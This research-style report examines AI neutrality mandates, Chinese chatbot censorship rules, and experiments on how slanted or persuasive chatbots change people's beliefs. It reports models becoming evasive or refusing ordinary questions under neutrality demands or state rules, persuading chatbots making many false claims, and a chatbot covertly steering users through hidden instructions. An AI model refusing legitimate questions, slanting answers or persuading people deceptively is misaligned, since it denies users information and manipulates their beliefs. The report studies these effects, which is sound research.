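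Later work has examined the effects of making a model more neutral, which is easiest to do by instructing it. Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. In their own test, its score for balanced tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4% as fully helpful answers became partly helpful. This is good evidence that a demand for neutrality can increase evasion, at least when a system prompt is the only tool.

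Users may not object to cautious answers. Hall and his colleagues found that models told to be neutral used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and that people trusted those answers more. That preference seems reasonable on the death penalty, but on global warming it would favor a model whose caution misleads an official.

Training can avoid much of the evasion. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding both balance and helpfulness. Its score for balanced tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. It scored 98% on Anthropic's test, higher than every leading model in their comparison. They warn that rewarding balance alone teaches a model to hedge and refuse.

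None of these scores measures truth, since a model could score well by writing two equally spirited essays with equally many errors. To learn whether neutrality training reduces accuracy, researchers would have to test the same model on disputed facts with known answers, before and after the training.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers some indirect reassurance. Three open models answering questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution did not resort to false balance when the user expressed doubt. However, a doubtful user influences a model much less than a developer does by training it to satisfy both parties.

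For an official who needs correct information, slant may also be a smaller problem than factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of those answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this figure is less useful because it combines three different faults.

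### Two explanations for the slant

Models lean left on most of these tests, but the tests don't show why. One explanation is that developers introduce the slant, deliberately or through their choice of raters and guidelines. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which models moved left after post-training. They also found a left-leaning slant in reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. A study described in PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* also supports this explanation.

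Grok shows the clearest signs of intervention. In the Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public views. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

The other explanation is that models reflect the politics of their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation between the politics of that text and the behaviour of the resulting models. This explanation also fits the results for Arya, which gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones even though Gab wanted a conservative chatbot.

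Some people argue that the sources lean left because the evidence does. That is plausible for climate change but not for the death penalty, where much of the dispute is moral and most Americans have long held the opposite view from the models. Text collections also overrepresent people who write a lot. A leftward slant on a question of values therefore needs to be explained by the sources or the training, but an answer that seems left-leaning on a settled question of fact may just reflect the evidence.

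The cause of a slant matters under the American rules because the executive order targets judgments that developers encode intentionally. A tester who finds a slant in a model's answers has not shown that anyone intended it. Records of what went into training would be better evidence of intent. The study of training data recommends that developers keep such records, on the grounds that full neutrality is unreachable.

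### What a contract test would need

A fair test would begin with a written definition of neutrality that puts accuracy ahead of balance, so that no vendor is marked down for a correct answer about global warming. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, gave its AI judges a definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and chose judges with different political leanings. An agency could do the same, and have people from both parties check a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

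Tests should score questions of value and questions of fact separately. For values, mirrored requests work well if people on both sides agree in advance that the pairs are fair. For facts, the agency needs an answer key, which is where a neutrality rule could most easily turn into official doctrine. The key should cover only what open research has settled, cite its sources and change when the research does. Where experts still disagree, the correct answer is to report the disagreement. Evasive answers should count as failures on both kinds of question, or the safest policy for vendors will be to have their models avoid answering.

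*ConsistencyAI* (2025) interprets the order's truth-seeking principle to mean that factual answers should stay the same whoever asks. A tester could check this without an answer key by asking the same question as a Republican veteran and then as a Democratic teacher, and comparing the facts in the answers. A model that misinformed everyone equally would pass, so this check can only supplement a test of accuracy.

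The agency should test the model as its staff will use it, with the same system prompt, search tools and languages, because a good result under one set of instructions may not hold under another. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that post-training made the output of Llama 3.1 8B politically neutral but left intact partisan patterns inside the model that could still steer it. One test before purchase is also not enough. Researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024 and found that the answers were sensitive to steering and that some associations shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

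A test should include more questions when failing it has more serious consequences. If a model treats 90% of 29 question pairs evenly, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and with 400 pairs it is about three. The contract should state the pass mark and the margin of error before testing starts.

GSA's contract clause already reserves the government's right to run its own tests. It makes sense to keep the questions secret before a test, because Phan and colleagues showed how much a thousand training prompts can raise a score, but not to keep the standard secret. An outside body could publish the method, release the questions after each round, and write new ones for the next. A vendor whose model failed could then see which answers counted against it and argue publicly that they were true.

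## Effects on research today

Content mandates could harm research by slowing AI developers or misleading scholars who use AI in their work. Testing a model's answers doesn't show whether mandates have had these effects. A government that objects to ideology in AI may also stop funding research on subjects it associates with that ideology.

### How far China's models are behind

Chinese developers face stricter content rules than their American rivals, so if such rules seriously slow AI research, the effect should be visible in China. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index, on which China's best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023. Its *Open-weight models* gives estimates for downloadable models, many of which are Chinese. Two government testing centres, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, have measured individual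 models.

| Estimate | Models | Subject | Months behind the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese models | General ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
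| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Zhipu | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking.

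The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

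The insiders blame two American measures. A rule of 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and a set of safeguards is meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The insiders don't mention content rules, though people at a Chinese company have good reason not to blame their own regulator.

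### Computing power and borrowed answers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also attributes the gap mainly to computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage limits how many ideas their researchers can try.

Distillation makes up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that it can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

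A tenfold shortage of computing power could produce a lag of several months without any content mandate. The mandate could still add a delay of a few weeks, which estimates this rough would not detect. Distillation could also hide a loss, because a Chinese company that trains on the answers of American models benefits from discoveries that researchers made outside China's rules. The gap therefore measures what Chinese companies can build with that help, rather than what they could have discovered alone.

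### Why the rules may cost developers little

Because the rules exempt AI that isn't offered to the public, laboratories can experiment with models that haven't passed the political tests. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that the first draft of the 2023 measures required all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect core socialist values. Early Chinese models drew on foreign open models whose training text included Wikipedia and Reddit, so the draft would have set companies back by months. The final version focused on what the public could see. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft rules.

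The rules also cover few subjects, and training a model to follow them takes little computing power. Suppose a developer prepares 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, which is the top of the range Ball and Hackemann cite. If each prompt and its reply together take 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the full set comes to 5 million tokens. Epoch AI reports that a developer can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, so the political examples would amount to roughly 0.1% of that. Paying staff to write, test and update the examples probably costs more than the computing.

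The Chinese state is also a major customer for AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. It also followed companies before and after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. They made more software for both government and commercial use, and were three times as likely to start exporting.

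Busy, fast-growing cities might have both more unrest and more innovative companies. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather to predict unrest, since weather affects whether people protest but not how good a local company's programmers are. They got similar results and found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

This is strong evidence that political control can fund innovation, but only in technology the state wants to be accurate. Police need cameras that identify the right protester, but a chatbot that gives vague answers about a protest may suit them. Beraja and colleagues also caution that most of the new products were small advances, and they don't consider repression the main source of China's AI innovation.

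The strictness of the rules also depends partly on how the industry is doing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by looser restrictions until early 2025 as the government tried to boost growth. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that officials are still weighing control against innovation. If they relax the rules whenever companies fall behind, a simple comparison over time could make loose rules appear to cause slow progress.

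### What compliance costs

Before its stock market listing in January 2026, Zhipu told investors that at least six sets of AI rules applied to it and that following them was a heavy burden. The Star reports that the company had to act as a gatekeeper against illegal information and could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant. These disclosures confirm that the burden exists but are weak evidence of its size, because companies list every plausible risk for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits.

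Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees needs the same minimum keyword library as Alibaba and must update it just as often. The rules are therefore more likely to discourage small developers than to stop large ones. Small companies can avoid much of the work by building on another company's filed model, but then they also get its restrictions.

Self-censorship is even harder to measure. *The effect of information controls on developers in China* (Knockel et al., 2018) found more than 1,000 Chinese blacklists on a popular code-sharing site, containing over 200,000 different keywords. Very few keywords appeared on more than one list. The lists seemed too long for individuals to have written and too different from each other to have come from one source.

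The blacklists show that censorship had reached ordinary programmers' projects years before chatbots. The government hadn't published a single list for developers to copy, so many of them seem to have guessed separately at what to block, which duplicates work and probably blocks more than any official intended. But a blacklist doesn't show what its programmer would have built without it, and a search of published code would miss the projects that programmers abandoned as too risky.

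### Scholarship that relies on restricted models

Social scientists and historians increasingly use language models to sort documents, and the models' errors can affect a study's conclusions. Suppose a researcher uses a model to find protests in a collection of news reports that covers 500 protests in China and 500 in India. The model misses 10% of the Indian protests and 40% of the Chinese ones, perhaps because it refuses to discuss some of the Chinese protests or labels them "public gatherings". The researcher counts 450 protests in India and 300 in China, and concludes that China had a third fewer, when the numbers were equal. Collecting more reports would not help, because the model would still miss a larger share of the Chinese protests.

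The best evidence that censorship can bias this kind of work predates chatbots. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. They used both to sort news headlines into positive and negative. The version trained on Baidu Baike was more likely to label headlines about democracy negative and headlines about the Communist Party positive. Both versions learned the sorting task from the same examples, so the difference came from the encyclopedias. However, the encyclopedias differed in more than censorship, since different people wrote them.

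Current models have also disrupted research tasks. Moonshot's service returned an error when it rejected financial questions, so Spörer noticed the rejections. A slanted label is much harder to spot. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) draws the same contrast for internet censorship in general.

A researcher can still catch many of these errors by checking the model's work in a few ways:

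- Record every refusal and empty reply separately. If the software counts them as "no protest", the missing events disappear without a trace.
- Read a random sample of the reports, including those the model marked as irrelevant, because that is where the missed protests are. With 50 known protests from each country, a difference between missing 40% and missing 10% would be almost four standard errors.
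- Change the place names in some reports and run them again. If the same march is a protest in Delhi but not in Chengdu, the country has affected the label.
- Repeat the work with a model from another country and read the reports on which the two disagree. Agreement is less informative, because the models may have learned from the same state media.

If a model refuses, the researcher may also want to know whether the cause is politics or ordinary caution about harm. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and gave them to seven models. They then extracted the subject of each prompt and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. Since that question is harmless, they treated a refusal as censorship. If R is the refusal rate for the original prompts and C the rate for the harmless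 questions, the share of refusals that disappeared is

S = 1 − C/R

A model that refused 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the harmless questions would score 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, so three quarters of its refusals would have depended on the request's wording. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the models censored to some extent. Their method measures refusals, so it would miss a model that answers questions about Tibet falsely.

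None of these studies traced a restricted chatbot's errors into a finished work of history or social science. They show that the errors can happen and how they would bias a result, but not how many published results the errors have changed. The risk is greatest for scholars who study contemporary China with Chinese models and check little by hand. A historian who uses a model to find documents and then reads them would probably catch a false description, but could still miss a document the model did not list.

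### What the US government stopped supporting

The US government has changed what AI research it supports, mostly through decisions separate from its rules for buying AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce the risks of their systems. The administration said it aimed to protect free speech and ensure that the AI it buys reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". It gave no separate reason for removing references to climate change, but elsewhere in the plan it promised to reject "radical climate dogma" to build the power supply that AI needs.

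Removing these references could affect what companies look for, even though it doesn't forbid any research, because many companies use the framework as a checklist. A company that no longer sees bias on the list may not test for it, and such tests sometimes reveal plain errors. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found that the software they studied underestimated how ill Black patients were.

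NIST had already changed what it wanted from outside researchers. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for members of its AI safety consortium no longer mentioned "AI fairness" or "responsible AI" and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The agreement also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that censorship and regulation had limited innovators under the guise of national security.

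The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, went further and began cancelling grants in April 2025. It ended awards that no longer matched its priorities, including those on DEI and misinformation. The NSF said that efforts to widen participation in science should not favour some groups over others, and that it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. In June a federal judge ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore cancelled grants to University of California researchers.

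The administration's concern about misinformation research has some basis, because software that identifies false posts can also help an official or a company suppress lawful ones. But researchers need similar methods to find out how often chatbots make false statements about vaccines or elections, so cancelling misinformation research makes it harder to check whether models meet the administration's own truth-seeking principle. The Action Plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so the government now pays for research on one kind of political bias while discouraging work on bias against demographic groups.

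These decisions are easy to confuse with the wider cuts to science. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, which would have affected even astronomy, a subject with little connection to AI politics. It proposed keeping AI spending at its existing level, and Congress largely rejected the overall cut. A laboratory that lost money in these years may have lost it because of its subject, general budget cuts or a dispute between the government and its university. The NSF didn't say in its announcement how many of the cancelled grants concerned AI.

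### A comparison that could measure lost discoveries

No one appears to have measured how many discoveries an AI content mandate has prevented. To study this, researchers could use two versions of the same model, only one of which had political training. They would give 60 teams of historians the same archive, from which a separate panel had already established 100 facts, half of them on restricted subjects. They would randomly assign 30 teams to the politically trained version and the rest to the other.

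Suppose teams with the unrestricted version found 70% of the facts on restricted subjects and teams with the restricted version found 58%, while on other subjects the figures were 72% and 71%. The loss from political training would be (70 − 58) − (72 − 71) = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes any general weakness in the restricted version. If teams typically varied by 15 points and there were 30 in each group, the 12-point difference on restricted subjects would have a standard error of √(15²/30 + 15²/30) ≈ 3.9 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The experiment would measure the loss in only one archive. To estimate the loss to a whole field, researchers would also need to know how many scholars use such models and how often they check the results.

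Researchers could measure effects on AI development by counting software releases. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used releases on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to measure developers' output around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. A similar study could compare Chinese developers of public chatbots with developers of exempt industrial AI, before and after the national testing standard took effect in November 2025. Researchers would have to account for companies that prepared early and for chip shortages that affected one group more.

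Researchers could compare US scientists who lost AI grants because of the grants' subject with US scientists who kept funding for similar projects that had received equally good reviews. They could count each group's papers, software and students. Many of the lost papers would have taken several years to appear, so a count made in 2026 would miss much of the damage.

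## Effects on what the public knows

Most people who ask a chatbot about a protest or a law will probably not check the reply. A content rule reduces what the public knows if altered answers change these people's beliefs. No one appears to have measured how a state-restricted chatbot's actual answers affect people's beliefs. The closest evidence comes from research on internet censorship and from experiments with chatbots that researchers slanted themselves.

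### What Beijing students did with an open internet

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a free tool for opening blocked websites to a random selection of the students who had no way around the Great Firewall. To encourage some of these students to read foreign news, they sent them newsletters about foreign news sites for two months. For another two months, these students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. Another group got the newsletters and quizzes without the tool, so that the researchers could check whether the materials alone changed anyone's views.

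Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of the users spent time on blocked news sites. The encouraged students went from almost no time on the Times' Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the quizzes ended. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to renew it.

The newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about the protests in Hong Kong and had 21.3% less trust in China's government, according to the Stanford SCCEI summary *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* They also became more pessimistic about the economy, even though the researchers paid for accurate forecasts. This pessimism was not clearly a gain in knowledge, since China's official growth rate rose slightly in 2017.

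Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the low demand, because a $2.50 quiz would hardly persuade someone who was afraid of the police. They think the students underestimated the value of what they were missing. The students attended elite universities, so the results may not apply to older or less educated people.

Knowledge also spread slowly between students. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving many more students access without encouragement would leave most of them uninformed, while encouraging all of them would eventually inform the whole student population.

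### Small obstacles and invisible gaps

The political scientist Margaret Roberts attributes this low demand partly to "friction", the small amounts of time, money or effort needed to reach information. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she explains that friction redirects people without making the censorship obvious. Getting around the firewall takes only some time and a little money, but the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, reports Roberts's estimate that only 1–5% of China's population does so regularly.

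A chatbot could make censored information much easier to reach. Chen and Yang's students had to visit an unfamiliar website to read about censored events, whereas a student who already uses a chatbot for homework could ask about them in the same window. Under a content rule, the student again needs a separate tool and a reason to use it. The student could therefore know much less than they would with an unrestricted chatbot, even if they know no less than before chatbots existed.

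How much people lose should also depend on what the restricted answer looks like. Roberts argues in *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) that people resist censorship only if they are aware of it, have a reason to seek the information and have the means to get it. A refusal at least makes them aware of it. Hobbs and Roberts found in *How sudden censorship can increase access to information* that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to reach it and went on to visit other banned sites. Some of the students in Chen and Yang's study also spent more time on The Economist's website after they noticed that the government had blocked it.

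People also notice when a chatbot refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants rated outright refusals far below full answers. But users may not look elsewhere for an answer if the refusal looks like a technical fault, as it did when Qwen's filter removed the name of China's leader, or if refusals are so common that users stop wondering about them.

Unlike a refusal, an omission does not warn people that information is missing. Chen and Yang cite research showing that people form biased beliefs because they fail to allow for information they have not seen. A confident falsehood should do more harm than an omission, since it also gives people a false belief. This ranking is plausible, but no one appears to have tested it by giving some people a refusal, others an omission and others a falsehood on the same subject.

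### How far slanted answers move people

Chatbots can change political opinions when instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. In the average condition, participants agreed with the model's position 9.4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

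Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims was then false. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

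The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. For a government that wants chatbots to defend its record, a long list of favourable facts may therefore work as well as lies. A ban on specific falsehoods would not stop this kind of persuasion.

Most content rules shape a chatbot's ordinary answers and don't order it to persuade users. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to these conditions. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans asked a chatbot with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions about obscure topics, such as a 1900 wildlife law. In about 81% of the opening questions, participants simply asked what the topic was. Their opinions generally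 moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own politics.

The participants also divided a city's spare funds among four services, with the chatbot's advice. On average, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. This suggests a chatbot can influence decisions through what it stresses or leaves out. The study was small, though, and used GPT-3.5, now an old model.

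*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate but slanted history changes readers' opinions. The study had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests of 1968, either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. Opinions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. Deliberately liberal summaries raised the average to 3.67, and conservative ones lowered it to 3.36. These shifts are small, but they came from two short texts with no false statements. The experiment measured opinions about strikes and school curricula, so it can't show whether the summaries made readers' understanding of the events less accurate.

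*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a model argued for or against it. Models could raise belief as well as lower it, so users can't count on recognising a false argument. The researchers had the model correct its false claims in a second conversation, which no one does for users of a real chatbot.

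### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments had to discuss the chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that requirement. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

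The steering moved opinions by 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, while a single openly persuasive conversation with a different group at the end moved them by 0.49 of a point. The steering had less effect mainly because it had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot, 40% of the steered group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their views moved by about 0.05/0.60 ≈ 0.08 of a point, which is still small.

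This experiment is the best evidence against the fear that a chatbot can change a population's politics by dropping hints. It is weaker evidence about content mandates, because a restricted chatbot can mislead people who ask about Tiananmen Square even if it never raises the subject itself. The experiment also concerned an opinion about policy, whereas a user who has never heard of an event has no existing belief that would lead them to doubt a false account of it.

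### How long effects last and whether warnings help

Some of the change in opinion persists. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect of steering on basic income showed no clear sign of building up over eight weeks. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

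In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that models may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut attitude change by about 48% without significantly lowering general trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no clear difference.

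Other studies are less encouraging. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises research in which warnings before or after use did not reduce a biased writing assistant's influence. This may be because people treat suggestions they have accepted as their own words. About 54% of Fisher's participants with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but their views moved about as much as the views of those who didn't. This comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed.

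A warning also can't supply a missing fact. It might make a user suspicious of an answer about Xinjiang, but the user would still need another source to learn what happened there. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

### Whether a rule could raise trust

A content rule could improve public knowledge if it made people trust accurate answers they would otherwise dismiss. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that perceived bias makes people harder to correct. They had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to persuade them while staying truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest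 version of this message reduced the correction to participants' beliefs by 28% and lowered the share who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Supporters of neutral purchasing rules can fairly cite this result. If Republicans ignore a chatbot's accurate account of trade deficits because they consider it left-wing, a credible guarantee of neutrality might help them learn. But officials who campaign for such a rule tell the public that chatbots are biased, which is close to the message that reduced learning in the experiment. A guarantee from one party's administration may also reassure its own voters while making the other party's voters more suspicious.

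Nobody appears to have tested whether a neutrality certificate or a label showing official approval affects whether people believe a chatbot. An obvious label to test is the model filing or registration number that Chinese apps already display. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) mentions an experiment in which government chatbots made Chinese citizens more willing to deal with the state online, but that willingness is different from believing what a chatbot says about history.

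In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that they were talking to either an American or a Chinese chatbot, though both were the same GPT-4o model. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less, but not its competence. Both versions changed their opinions to a similar extent. A national label can therefore affect how much people say they trust a chatbot without affecting how much it persuades them, at least in a short conversation.

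Higher trust in a model helps the public only if its answers are accurate. If an official seal made people more confident in a model that gave accurate medical advice, they would benefit, but the same seal on a model that gave a false account of Tiananmen Square would make the error harder to correct.

A rule might also correct an existing slant. Shu's participants became slightly more liberal after reading GPT-4o's default history than after reading Wikipedia. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave value surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. Chinese regulators can reasonably object to that. But a model can learn to understand Chinese family values without leaving out facts about Chinese history, so this objection supports adjusting values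 but not restricting information.

### Rival sources and a common test

In Chen and Yang's experiment, students with free access to rival sources mostly ignored them. This weakens the most common reassurance about mandates, which is that people don't depend on one chatbot because they also read newspapers, talk to friends and can try a competing model. But the experiment also shows that people who start using a better source may keep doing so.

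Competing models sometimes offer similar views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no significant overall differences in how six models changed people's beliefs in discussions of 12 political topics. Models differ much more on subjects that only one government restricts. Users can correct a Chinese model's account of the Tiananmen protests with an American model's, although the American model may also have been trained on some Chinese state media.

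A simple calculation shows how much a second opinion helps. Suppose 20% of a model's answers on some subject are false, 10% of users ask a second model, and it repeats the false answer 30% of the time. If users who get conflicting answers always work out which is right, the share left with a false answer is

20% × (1 − 0.10 × 0.70) = 18.6%

If every legal model must give the same false answer, the second opinion is useless and the share stays at 20%. The direct benefit of competition is small here because so few people check.

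Competition probably helps more through the errors found by the few people who compare models than through the second opinions those people get. A company that hears of an error can act on it for every user, as Google did with Gemini's historical pictures. A correction that removed 15 of the 20 percentage points of false answers would do far more good than the second opinions. When a common rule requires the error, critics can still find it with a foreign model or an archive, but no company bound by the rule can legally fix it.

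Models that must pass the same test can still behave differently. Chinese models' refusal rates vary widely, so a user refused by one may get an answer from another. But where a true answer would count as a violation, having many services to choose from offers little protection. A narrow ban on Holocaust denial, by contrast, leaves companies free to compete over how well they explain the evidence.

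### People who learn mainly from chatbots

None of these experiments shows what happens to a population after years of restricted answers. The participants were mostly adults who had learned about the world from schools, books and websites before they used the chatbot. A child who learns history mainly by asking one model questions would have fewer existing beliefs to compare with its answers. In *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019), Yang suggests that growing up with a blocked internet helped produce the low demand for foreign news among the students he studied. Restricted chatbots might have the same effect, or young people might learn to distrust them on politics.

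Experiments also change AI answers for only a few people, so a participant who picks up a false claim can still hear the truth from a roommate, a teacher or a newspaper. A national rule changes the answers that roommates, teachers and journalists get too, so fewer people can correct one another. The long-run effect on public knowledge could therefore be larger than a short experiment suggests, but no one has measured it.
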